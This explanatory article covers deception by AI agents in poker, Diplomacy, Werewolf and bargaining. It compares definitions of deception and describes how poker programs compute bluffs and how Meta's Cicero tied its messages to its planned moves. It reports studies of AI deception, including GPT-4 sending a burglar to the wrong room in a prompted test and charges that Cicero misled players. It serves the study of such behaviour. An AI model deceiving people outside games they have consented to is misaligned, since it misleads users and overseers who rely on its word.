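# Deception by AI agents in negotiation, Diplomacy and social deduction games

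## The games and what counts as deception in them

For decades researchers tested game-playing AI on chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. In poker, the board game Diplomacy, party games such as Werewolf, and bargaining over goods, a player knows something the others do not and can gain when they guess it wrong. AI systems now play all of these. Poker programs bet on weak hands at calculated rates, Meta's Cicero (2022) plays Diplomacy, and large language models bargain and hide secret roles in ordinary conversation. Whether such a system deceives anyone depends partly on what it does and partly on the definition of deception, which writers on the subject do not agree on.

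### The rules

Heads-up poker has two players. In Texas hold'em, the version discussed here, each player holds two private cards, and the dealer lays out five shared cards in three stages. The players bet before the shared cards appear and again after each stage. A player can match the opponent's bet, raise it, or fold, which gives up the pot (the money staked so far). If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. A player with poor cards can therefore still win if the opponent folds. Bluffing means betting as if one's hand were stronger than it is.

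Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer published in 1959, has seven players, each in charge of one European power on a map of 1901. Thirty-four of the map's regions contain supply centres. Players may keep as many armies and fleets as they have centres, and a player with 18 centres wins. Every turn begins with negotiation, much of it private, in which players may promise anything and no promise is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. There are no dice and every unit is equally strong, so a unit can't dislodge a defender unless a neighbouring unit gives up its own move to support the attack. The supporting unit may belong to another player, so players need allies, and a false promise of support can do a lot of damage.

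Werewolf, also called Mafia, is the best-known social deduction game. In these games some players have secret roles, and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. Dmitry Davidoff devised Werewolf in 1986 as a psychology student in Moscow. A few players are werewolves and know one another; the rest are villagers and know only their own role. At night the werewolves secretly kill someone, and during the day the survivors argue and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when there are as many of them as villagers. Most versions include a seer, a villager who learns one player's allegiance each night, and anyone may claim to be the seer. The werewolves' private knowledge gives them a large advantage. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel showed in 2006 that without a seer the two sides are evenly matched when the number of werewolves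 is proportional to the square root of the number of players. In their simulation, 50 werewolves among 10,000 players had almost an even chance of winning. With a seer, the werewolves must make up a fixed share of all players for the sides to be evenly matched.

Three variants come up often in AI research. In the video game *Among Us*, impostors sabotage a ship and kill crewmates, and the players meet to discuss and vote after someone finds a body. In *Avalon*, nobody dies. Players vote on who goes on each quest, and a traitor on the team can secretly make it fail. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the traitors are but has to hide it, because the traitors win if they identify him at the end. In *Blood on the Clocktower*, a storyteller runs the game and gives some players false information, and dead players can keep talking.

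In item bargaining, two players divide a small pool of goods, such as books, hats and balls. Each player knows what the items are worth to them but not to the other player. They talk, and if they fail to agree on a split, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about the balls can pretend to want the hats and then "concede" them in exchange for the balls.

### Why practice against oneself is enough for poker

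Heads-up poker is a zero-sum game, since whatever one player wins the other loses. Write *u(x, y)* for the first player's average winnings when that player uses strategy *x* and the opponent uses *y*. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that, if players may randomise,

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u(x, y)* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u(x, y)* = *v*.

The number *v* is the value of the game. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the first player at least *v* against any opponent. If the players swap seats between hands, *v* averages out to zero, so a program with such a strategy does not lose to anyone in the long run. The program can find this strategy without playing against humans, through self-play. It plays copies of itself and shifts towards whatever would have done better, and with suitable methods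 the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

None of this holds in a mixed-motive game, in which players gain from cooperating but also compete. Suppose two players divide ten coins. Each names a demand; if the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Seven and three is an equilibrium, and so is five and five. A program playing against a copy of itself may learn to demand seven while the copy settles for three. It will then get nothing from a person who expects half and demands five, because self-play cannot teach it what people expect.

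In a two-player zero-sum game, a message that helped the sender would hurt the receiver, so the receiver does best to ignore it. Messages matter in Diplomacy because two allies can both gain. Werewolf is a mixed case because the two camps have exactly opposed interests, but the villagers must cooperate without knowing who the other villagers are. A phrase such as "I will support you" has meaning only by convention, and copies of a program can settle on conventions that no human shares. A system meant to play these games with people therefore has to fit the way people play and speak.

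### One broken promise, several definitions

Suppose that in a game of Diplomacy, Germany holds Munich, Austria has an army in neighboring Bohemia, and Italy has one in neighboring Tyrolia. Italy promises to support an Austrian attack on Munich, so Austria sends its army forward and leaves Vienna empty. When the players reveal their orders, Italy has sent its army into Vienna instead.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" to serve some end other than telling the truth. They chose this wording to avoid having to settle whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. It requires only a regular pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. In Diplomacy, a single betrayal is therefore weak evidence of deception, but a program that repeatedly promises not to attack and then attacks is deceptive,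 regardless of its internal workings.

A survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), also titled *AI Deception*, leaves intent out too but adds a condition about benefit. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own and acts rationally on it, and the action actually or potentially benefits the sender. Italy's message clearly meets this definition. The benefit condition excludes invented facts that gain the sender nothing, which is how the survey separates deception from hallucination, where a model fabricates content by mistake.

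Definitions based only on behaviour can label a system deceptive even if it has no mechanism for deceiving. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with two fair coins. One decides whether a system writes that it will trade on insider information, the other whether it writes that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the system writes that it will trade and will not admit it, though neither coin has anything to do with misleading anyone. The word "systematic" in Park and colleagues' definition partly guards against this, since fair coins produce no pattern. Biased coins would produce one, but Shkolnikov points out that they would still have no deceptive mechanism. He proposes testing whether a model favours the false report only when it brings an advantage. In Diplomacy, a program that breaks its promises mostly when it could take an undefended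 centre gives better evidence of deception than one that breaks them at random.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) restores intention to the definition of deception and tries to avoid guessing at inner states. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates that definition: an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe it. Belief and intention are both defined by what the agents would do in other circumstances. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently on observing that it is false. S intends an outcome if S would have been content with another policy had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

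Their worked example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees this and decides whether to attack, which T wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. If a weak S retreats, it reveals that it is weak and gets only 1 point. If it defends, T believes it is strong and doesn't attack, so S gets 2. S therefore always defends. The test for intention fixes T's decision at "no attack". A weak S would then rather retreat, for 3 points instead of 2. This shows that it defended only to influence T, and all three conditions hold.

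Belief in this sense does not require certainty. T knows that one defender in ten is weak, but acts as it would if it were sure. This definition makes programs easier to test, but it also means that a poker player who folds to a bluff "falsely believes" in the strong hand even while suspecting the truth. For related reasons, people dispute whether a poker bluff should count as deception at all.

Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A lie that Austria sees through is still a lie, but it is not deception, which requires that somebody hold a false belief as a result. A true statement can also deceive. If Austria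 asks about the plan and Italy replies, truthfully, that Munich cannot hold out against the two of them, Italy's reply is an equivocation, an evasive answer that misleads without a falsehood.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan went further in 1977. On their account, a person can deceive by omission, by letting someone else acquire or keep a false belief, and can deceive without meaning to. They even count cases in which the victim merely lacks a true belief. Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that being ignorant is not the same as being mistaken. In Diplomacy, Italy's silence about its plans helps sustain a false belief if Austria assumes that the border is safe, but only leaves Austria ignorant if Austria has never thought about those plans. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, holds that half-truths and other deceptive omissions can be as common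 and as dangerous as outright lies, and that silence can itself be a lie where people would take it as a communication. For example, if the players in a game of Werewolf have just agreed that the seer will speak up now, a seer who stays silent has in effect denied the role.

The table below classifies the acts under each definition. The behavioural column uses Park and colleagues' definition, the intentional column uses the three conditions, and the broad column uses Chisholm and Feehan's definition.

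| Act | Behavioural | Intentional | Broad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie: Italy promises support with its army already bound for Vienna | Yes, if there is a pattern | Yes, if Austria acts on it | Yes, if Austria believes it |
| Bluff: a large bet on a weak hand makes the opponent fold | Yes, if there is a pattern | Yes, if the opponent would have called on seeing the cards | Yes, if the opponent believes in the hand |
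| Equivocation: "Munich cannot hold out against the two of us" | Yes, if there is a pattern | Yes, if meant to empty Vienna | Yes, if it misleads |
| Withholding: Italy promises nothing and lets Austria assume the border is safe | Doubtful, since Italy did not induce the belief | Yes, if Italy keeps quiet so that Vienna stays empty | Yes |
| Broken commitment: Italy meant its promise, then changed its mind | Yes, if there is a pattern | Not the promise; perhaps the later silence | Yes, even without intent |

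The bottom row, broken commitments, is the hardest to classify. A player breaks a commitment by promising one action and then taking another, whatever the reason, and the record of a game shows only the promise and the action. Suppose Italy made Austria a promise it meant to keep, then broke it because Germany made a better offer ten minutes later. Italy didn't lie, but it left Austria with a belief that Italy now knew to be false, and whether that is deception depends on whether omissions count. The formal definition is little help here, because the games that Sahbane and colleagues analyse last a single step, which leaves players no time to change their minds. Park and colleagues count a commitment as honest only if the player means it when making it and then upholds it. Every broken promise is a deception by that standard, but the number of broken promises is only an upper limit on the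 number that were lies when made.

### Consent, and what a lie in a game is evidence of

Players of these games know that others may mislead them. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely. Someone who has consented to hear untruths has given up that right, so on his view an untruth told to them is not a lie. The philosopher Thomas Carson reaches a similar conclusion about two hardened negotiators who both routinely misstate their limits. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", he does not guarantee that it is true, so he does not lie by Carson's definition. Roy Sorensen, however, calls such a statement a bald-faced lie. Others object that definitions like Grotius's are too lax because they excuse some untruths by not counting them as lies.

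Carson's argument suits poker and hard bargaining better than Diplomacy. Diplomacy players accept the risk of betrayal but still rely on what others tell them, because nobody gets far alone. If they put no faith in one another's promises, Austria would not have moved any armies in response to Italy's message. Consent bears on whether Italy did anything wrong, but Austria still held a false belief, which is what most definitions of deception are about. Players agree to false promises about moves, but they have hardly agreed to let an opponent gain extra time by inventing an illness, and a player who mistakes a program for a person has not agreed to that mistake. Park and colleagues' charges against Cicero include both conduct that players agree to and conduct that they do not.

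A system's capability for deception is how well it can deceive when it tries, and its propensity is how often it deceives when it doesn't need to. Park and colleagues describe a test by Hagendorff in which a language model shares a house with a burglar who is after the more expensive of two items. The prompt tells the model that it wants to prevent the theft and asks which room it would recommend to the burglar. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, sent the burglar to the wrong room 98.33% of the time. This is strong evidence of capability but very little evidence of propensity, since, as Shkolnikov objects, the prompt supplied both the goal and the facts that made deception the solution.

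The same objection applies to most social deduction games. A model playing a werewolf can hardly follow its instructions honestly, and Shkolnikov argues that assigning a goal to a character in a prompt does not make it the model's own goal, though he does not think this makes the behaviour harmless. Evidence about a model's propensity to deceive has to come from cases where it could realistically have been honest, such as when it plays a villager with nothing to hide and lies anyway. Diplomacy is more informative about this than Werewolf because no rule requires a player to lie, and a player who keeps every promise can still win.

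## How poker programs bluff

A poker program that bluffs well calculates how often to bet each kind of hand, rather than looking for good moments to mislead an opponent. The resulting strategy bets some weak hands. An example with a single final bet shows why.

### How many bets should be bluffs

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, all the shared cards are on the table, and one player can either bet 100 or check (decline to bet). This player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one, and must fold or call (match the bet) if the player bets.

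If a share *b* of the bets are bluffs, a call wins 200 chips (the pot plus the bet) with probability *b* and loses 100 otherwise. On average it gains 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*), which is zero when *b* is one third. The opponent should always call if the bettor bluffs more often than that, and always fold if the bettor bluffs less often, so that strong hands win only the original pot.

The opponent's calling rate follows in the same way. If the opponent calls with probability *c*, a bluff wins 100 chips with probability 1 − *c* and loses 100 with probability *c*, so its average gain is zero when *c* is one half. If the opponent calls less often, the bettor should bet every worthless hand, and if more often, none. When one third of bets are bluffs and the opponent calls half the time, neither player can gain by changing, so the two rates form an equilibrium. For a bet of *s* chips into a pot of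 *P*, the bluffing share is *s*/(*P* + 2*s*) and the calling rate is *P*/(*P* + *s*). The bluffing share therefore rises with the size of the bet, from a quarter for a bet of half the pot to two fifths for a bet of twice the pot.

At these rates a bluff earns nothing on average, the same as checking and losing. Bluffing increases profit by making strong hands win more. Because the opponent has to call half the time, a strong hand wins 100 chips half the time and 200 the other half, an average of 150. Without any bluffs it would win 100.

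In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a game small enough to solve completely. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take a card. The first player can bet one chip or check. After a check, the second player can bet or check. Whoever faces a bet calls or folds, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins.

In equilibrium the first player bets a jack with some probability α between 0 and 1/3, and a king with probability 3α. This player always checks a queen, then calls with probability α + 1/3 if the opponent bets. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet knows that the bettor has a jack or a king. Kings bet three times as often as jacks, so a quarter of the bets are bluffs. A call risks one chip to win three, which makes calling and folding equally good. The second player calls with the queen a third of the time and always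 with the king. A first player who bets a jack therefore gets called two thirds of the time, and the bluff breaks even.

The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average whatever α is, so setting α to zero and never bluffing does not increase the loss. To play perfectly, the second player must bluff by betting a third of the jacks after a check.

### Learning the rates from regret

Texas hold'em is too complex to solve by hand, so most strong poker programs find their bluffing rates with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program starts with an arbitrary strategy, usually one that gives every action the same probability, and plays against itself. At each decision point, it calculates the regret for each action, which is what that action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy minus what the program's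 current mix of actions earned. It multiplies this regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to this point if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the method is called "counterfactual". It then adds the result to a running total *R(a)* for each action *a*.

The next strategy comes from a rule called regret matching:

*p(a)* = max(*R(a)*, 0) / sum over all actions *b* of max(*R(b)*, 0).

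If no total is positive, all actions get equal probability.

With the worthless hand from the example above, and leaving out the weighting, the program starts by betting half the time, and its opponent calls 30% of bets. A bet earns 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 chips and a check earns 0, so the current mix earns 20. The regrets are +20 for betting and −20 for checking. Only betting has a positive total, so the program always bets in the next round. If the opponent, which is also learning, now calls 90% of the time, a bet earns −80, and so does the program's strategy, because it always bets. The regret is 0 for betting and +80 for checking. Adding these to the first round's regrets gives totals of 20 for betting and 60 for checking, so the program will next bluff with probability 20/80, or one quarter.

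The strategy can keep swinging like this, but its average approaches an equilibrium, and the guaranteed limit on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. According to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 rounds. The program bets weak hands because betting them would have earned more in earlier rounds, and nothing in the procedure refers to deceiving anyone.

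In 2015 a program called Cepheus used a variant of CFR to come very close to solving heads-up limit hold'em, in which all bets have a fixed size. Even a perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it. (The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes before the cards are dealt, and researchers use it as a unit for winnings.)

### Searching during play

Heads-up no-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points. Earlier programs grouped similar hands and bet sizes until about 10^14 decision points were left, solved that smaller game in advance, and translated each real situation into it. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that one such program, Claudico, lost to professionals in 2015 by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand, when professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. A simple exploiting program could beat four others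 by more than 3,000 thousandths per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750.

DeepStack works out its strategy for each situation as it arises. This is harder in poker than in chess because a poker position has no fixed value. The value of facing a bet depends on how often the bettor bluffs, which depends on how both players would have acted with other cards. DeepStack therefore keeps two lists. One gives the probability of each hand it could hold, given its actions so far. The other gives, for each hand the opponent could hold, a limit on what the opponent could expect to win.

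At each turn DeepStack runs CFR on the next few actions, with betting restricted to two or three sizes plus an all-in bet. Where the search stops, a neural network estimates the value of every possible hand for both players. The Alberta and Prague team trained this network on millions of randomly generated poker situations that they had already solved. The search takes under five seconds on one graphics card. DeepStack then acts, throws the strategy away and updates its lists. Moravčík and colleagues prove that such a search stays close to equilibrium if the network's estimates are good and CFR runs long enough, but the proof does not hold when the program considers only a few bet sizes.

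The first list produces the bluffs. DeepStack calculates the probability of each action for every hand it could have, then acts on the probabilities for the hand it holds. Suppose strong and worthless hands are equally likely, and the solution bets all the strong hands and half the worthless ones. After a bet, the list gives a two-thirds chance of a strong hand and a one-third chance of a worthless one, which is what an opponent who knew the strategy could infer. DeepStack doesn't need to estimate what this particular opponent believes, and it doesn't track which hands the opponent is likely to have.

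Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, combined both approaches. It played the early betting rounds from a strategy computed in advance for a simplified game and, according to Moravčík and colleagues, re-solved the situation only near the end of a hand. Pluribus, which the same two researchers presented in 2019, plays six-player poker. It also starts from a precomputed strategy, learned through self-play, and then looks a few moves ahead, assuming that each opponent may continue in one of several ways, such as folding or raising more than usual. Like DeepStack, it works out what it would do with every possible hand before acting on the hand it holds.

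The table gives the main results against professionals, with winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The figures for Libratus and Pluribus come from Brown and Sandholm's papers in *Science* (2018 and 2019).

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Average win | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, heads-up | 44,852 | 492 | More than 4 standard deviations above zero |
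| Libratus | 4 professionals, heads-up | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus | 5 at a time, from a pool of 13 professionals | 10,000 | 48, corrected for luck | Standard error 25 |

These margins can't be used to rank the programs, because their opponents differed. Libratus faced heads-up specialists, while DeepStack played opponents from 17 countries recruited with help from the International Federation of Poker, and only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands requested. Against those 11, DeepStack's estimated margin was 394, and its wins over ten of them were statistically significant. Its overall margin was 486 after a correction that removes much of the luck of the cards, more than 20 standard deviations above zero. The evidence for Pluribus is much weaker. In a second experiment, five copies of Pluribus played one human at a time, Darren Elias or Chris Ferguson, for 5,000 hands each.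 They won 32 on average with a standard error of 15, which is about two standard errors above zero.

All three programs received only the cards they were allowed to see and the betting history as input. They had no access to tells from their opponents' faces or talk, and they gave their opponents no such tells.

### Equilibrium play and exploitation

A program that plays an equilibrium strategy has little reason to study its opponent. In the example with the pot of 100, suppose the opponent calls only 30% of bets. Each bluff then earns an average of 40 chips, but each strong hand earns only 130 instead of 150. With one bluff for every two strong hands, the program still averages 100 chips per bet, the same as against a perfect opponent, so it gains nothing from this particular mistake.

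A program exploiting such an opponent would bet every worthless hand and earn 40 chips each time. But if the program bets every hand and half of them are worthless, an opponent who notices can call every time and win an average of 50 chips per call. Exploiting an opponent therefore requires a model of their play that stays correct as they adjust.

Equilibrium programs beat professionals because people also make mistakes that cost them chips outright. In Kuhn's game, a player who calls a bet with a jack always loses the extra chip. Hold'em allows far more such mistakes, and the programs win when their opponents make them.

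DeepStack did not adapt to individual opponents. Its choices involved chance, but the probabilities in a given situation were the same against everyone. Pluribus did not model individual opponents either. Libratus did change during its match. Overnight, it computed responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that its prepared strategy had left out. This closed gaps in its own play but did not target any one player's habits.

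### Solly and the extra bluff

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) chose Liar's Poker for *Beyond Reasoning* because every player stays in until the end, whereas most hands of six-player hold'em come down to two players after the first round of betting. Each player holds a private row of digits. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s", and each bid must be higher than the last. If all the other players challenge a bid, the bidder can let it stand or replace it once with a higher one (a rebid). The bidder wins one unit from every other player if the final bid is right, and pays each of them one unit if it is wrong.

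The program Solly learned the game through self-play, using a neural network that takes in the state of the game and outputs a probability for each bid and for a challenge. It does not search during play. Its opponents had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s, but these games were small versions with three or five digits per hand. Over 100 hands against two of these players at a time, Solly won 17 units with a standard error of 15. Against one player, it lost 4 units in the three-digit game and won 10 in the five-digit game, each with a standard error of 10. All three results are compatible with equal skill.

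In the three-player game, Solly rebid in about 33% of hands, while each human did so in about 8%. Solly developed this habit through self-play, without being taught it by people. Dewey and colleagues interpret the difference as more bluffing, and add that experienced players had long considered such frequent rebidding a mistake. However, a rebid is not always a bluff, because a player with a strong hand may first bid on another digit to see how the others react.

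Programs that Dewey and colleagues trained to beat Solly won about 0.25 units per round in the three-player game. Solly cannot adjust to such opponents because it does not learn during play. With three players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy would not guarantee that it avoids losses, because each player's winnings also depend on how the other two players' strategies interact. When Solly played two copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the copies bid so predictably that one could infer the other's hand from its bids. Over 100 rounds, one copy won 15 units, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3.

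### Language models at the poker table

General language models learn about poker from text instead of billions of practice hands. In Dewey and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 and o3 mostly calculated the odds, bid accordingly and assumed that nobody was bluffing. GPT-4.1 never rebid in 1,000 hands. Solly beat it in 60% of them, and beat o3 in 55%. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also lost to Solly when they played without help. Most did better when the prompt included Solly's own probability of making each move, and some beat it. The models seem to have had more trouble working out the right mixture of bids than acting on it.

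o3 won a five-day hold'em tournament of nine chatbots in 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes most of the top models as competent players that had trouble with bluffing, table position and basic arithmetic. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker programs rather than play the game directly. The best models' programs tended to be balanced or aggressive, and weaker models' programs tended to be more defensive.

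Short matches are very weak evidence of skill. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), nine models each played 100 hands against the poker program Slumbot. GPT-5-mini won 2.355 big blinds per hand, nearly five times DeepStack's margin over professionals, while the larger GPT-5 lost. With so few hands, luck can easily explain both results. Moravčík and colleagues warn that even the 80,000 hands of the Claudico match may have been too few to separate players of clearly different skill.

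The largest comparison comes from Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, Google's data science site. It also hosts a Werewolf contest. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a heads-up poker tournament for language models, with a leaderboard to follow on 4 February. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led "all rankings" there, but it appeared before the poker leaderboard was due. In the later poker ratings, Gemini 3 Flash is 22nd of 28 models.

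*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) publishes those ratings, with data up to October 2026. They are based on 29,932 matches of 100 hands each. The platform deals the same cards again with the seats swapped, which removes some of the luck. GPT-6 Astra leads with 439 points, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412, though the uncertainty ranges of all three overlap. o3, which won the 2025 tournament, has 333. By the rating formula, GPT-6 Astra should beat it in about 65% of matches. Strength in other games does not reliably carry over to poker. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks tenth of 39 models across all ten games on the platform, but second to last at poker.

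The models have therefore improved at poker relative to one another. But the ratings are based only on wins and losses against other language models, so they do not measure how often a model bluffs, how close its bluffing comes to the equilibrium rate, or how well it would play against DeepStack or a professional.

### Whether a bluff is deception

John von Neumann, who founded game theory, said that real life consists of "bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Park and colleagues also count Pluribus's bluffs as AI deception. Researchers who build deceptive game programs often don't define deception. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report that 39% of the 18 papers they reviewed gave no formal definition.

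One argument against calling an equilibrium bluff deception is that it gives the opponent no false impression of the odds. If the opponent knows that one third of the bets are bluffs, they can correctly infer from a bet that the hand is strong with probability two thirds. The bettor conceals only which of the two hands it is. A program could even publish its complete strategy before the match, because the guarantee that comes with an equilibrium strategy holds against an opponent who has read it, as long as the cards and the random choices stay secret. Italy's promise to Austria in the Diplomacy example, by contrast, would have failed if Italy had announced that it breaks such promises whenever Vienna is empty, because Austria would not have sent its army away.

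Those who call bluffing deception can answer that the single hand matters too. The bet makes an opponent with better cards fold, and the bettor gets the pot. Under the formal definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, this is deception if the opponent would have called after seeing the bettor's cards.

But that definition infers belief from action, which works badly when the opponent chooses at random. At equilibrium the opponent calls half the bets. The definition counts each fold as a belief that the bettor's hand is strong and each call as a belief that it is weak, so the opponent holds a "false belief" whenever they fold to a bluff or call a strong hand. This happens on exactly half of all bets, even if the opponent estimates the odds perfectly. The definition therefore cannot distinguish an unlucky guess from a mistaken belief in this case.

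A better reason to speak of deception is that human opponents usually don't know how often the program bluffs. The professionals who played DeepStack could not look up its probabilities, and a few thousand hands reveal little about any one situation. People instead rely on what they know about other people. A Liar's Poker veteran who is used to seeing rebids in 8% of hands may take a rebid from Solly as a sign of strength when Solly is bluffing. The veteran then holds a false belief, and Solly profits from it. The same move would not mislead somebody who had studied Solly's strategy.

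An equilibrium bluff is therefore concealment when the opponent knows how often the program bluffs. It can deceive an opponent who does not know the rate, whether or not they could learn it, even though the program does not use their ignorance to choose its move. Deception is clearer when a program bluffs more because a particular opponent folds too often, since its extra profit depends on that opponent continuing to misjudge its bets.

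Even when a bluff does deceive, Starace and colleagues consider deception of minimal concern in a bounded setting where participants know about it beforehand, and poker is such a setting. Poker bluffs are also weak evidence of how likely a program is to deceive when honesty would serve it equally well. Kuhn's first player comes closest to facing that choice, because that player loses nothing by never bluffing. CFR may still arrive at a strategy that bluffs there, because the regret totals do not favour an honest strategy over an equally profitable one that bluffs.

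## How Cicero planned its moves and wrote its messages

To play Diplomacy with people, a program has to choose its moves and negotiate in writing with six opponents, whereas poker programs bluff without saying anything. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) presented Meta's Cicero, the first program to do both at a human level. Cicero had ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game in an online league. One part of it plans moves and another writes messages, and Meta's researchers connected the two so that Cicero would write about the moves it was planning at that moment. Critics dispute that this made Cicero honest, and the design still left ways for it to mislead people.

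Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) describes four steps behind each message. Cicero first predicts what every player will do, based on the board and its conversations. It refines these predictions by planning, and picks a move for itself and one for the player it is writing to. A language model then writes several candidate messages about those two moves, and filters discard the bad ones. Cicero plans again every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the last move it planned.

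### Teaching a language model to write about given moves

The researchers had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, including 40,408 in which players exchanged a total of 12.9 million messages. The dialogue model began as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), already trained on internet text. The researchers trained it further to predict each message from what its sender could see, including the board, recent orders and the sender's conversations with all six other players. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) add in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the model received the sender's skill rating, from 1 to 5. During play, Cicero always set this rating to 5 so that the model would write like the better players.

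A model trained only in this way would imitate human conversation regardless of Cicero's plans. Each training message therefore came with an intent, which is a set of moves for the sender and the recipient. For example, if the intent is for the sender's army to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the model may write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

The game records contain no intents, so the researchers had to infer them. The two players' later moves are unreliable evidence of intent, because they don't match the message if the sender lied or later changed plans. In the earlier example, Italy promises to support Austria's attack on Munich and then sends its army into Vienna. A model trained on messages paired with later moves would learn to promise help at Munich when it plans to attack Vienna.

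The researchers instead trained a separate model to predict moves from conversations, and tried to keep lies out of its training data. Because nobody had labeled the lies, they used an early dialogue model to estimate, for each turn, how likely one player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset. They chose 5% as a cut-off, not as an estimate of how often people lie.

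To label a message, the researchers gave the trained model the conversation up to that point and added the line "I've entered those orders" from each player. The model then predicted moves as if the two had agreed and stopped talking. On 194 hand-labelled messages, its predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic version. Removing the suspected lies accounted for the last four percentage points of this gain.

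Only the labelling model learned from the "truthful" subset. The dialogue model still learned from messages by players who lied, but those messages were labelled with the moves they implied. Italy's false promise would therefore become an example of what to write when a player actually plans to help at Munich.

Two Diplomacy experts on the team rated messages from 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written each one. The version given intents wrote messages consistent with the plan 93% of the time, before any filtering. A version given the board position but no intents did so 83% of the time.

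### Predicting the other players

Cicero's forecasts start from another model that imitates people. Given the board and Cicero's conversations, it estimates how likely a player is to give each possible set of orders. These probabilities are the anchor policy.

An imitation model alone is easy to manipulate. In one position that Brown and colleagues describe, the model predicted a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now predicted an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium. In human games people rarely send such thanks unless there is an agreement, so the model treated the thanks as evidence of one.

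Cicero therefore adjusts the anchor policy with a planning algorithm called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed for Diplomacy without messages. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to act as people usually do. Let *π* be a player's policy, *τ* the anchor policy, and *u(π)* the player's expected score given how the others play. The player maximises

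*u(π)* − λ · *D(π‖τ)*, where *D(π‖τ)* = sum over actions *a* of *π(a)* · log(*π(a)*/*τ(a)*).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as *π* puts more probability on actions that are rare under *τ*. The number λ sets the price of departing from human habits. If *Q(a)* is the expected score from action *a*, the best policy is

*π(a)* = *τ(a)* · exp(*Q(a)*/λ) / sum over all actions *b* of *τ(b)* · exp(*Q(b)*/λ).

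As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person playing Italy has promised to support Austria at Munich but could take Vienna instead. Given the conversation, the anchor policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to keeping the promise and 0.1 to attacking. Italy's expected score is 0.5 if it keeps the promise and 0.6 if it attacks, on a scale where 1 is outright victory. With λ = 0.1, the two weights are 0.9 × e⁵ ≈ 133.6 and 0.1 × e⁶ ≈ 40.3, so the planner predicts an attack with probability 40.3/173.9, or 23%. The penalty for departing from the anchor keeps this figure low. Always attacking has an expected score of 0.6, but the penalty subtracts 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23, leaving 0.37. Attacking 23% of the time gives 0.516 after the penalty.

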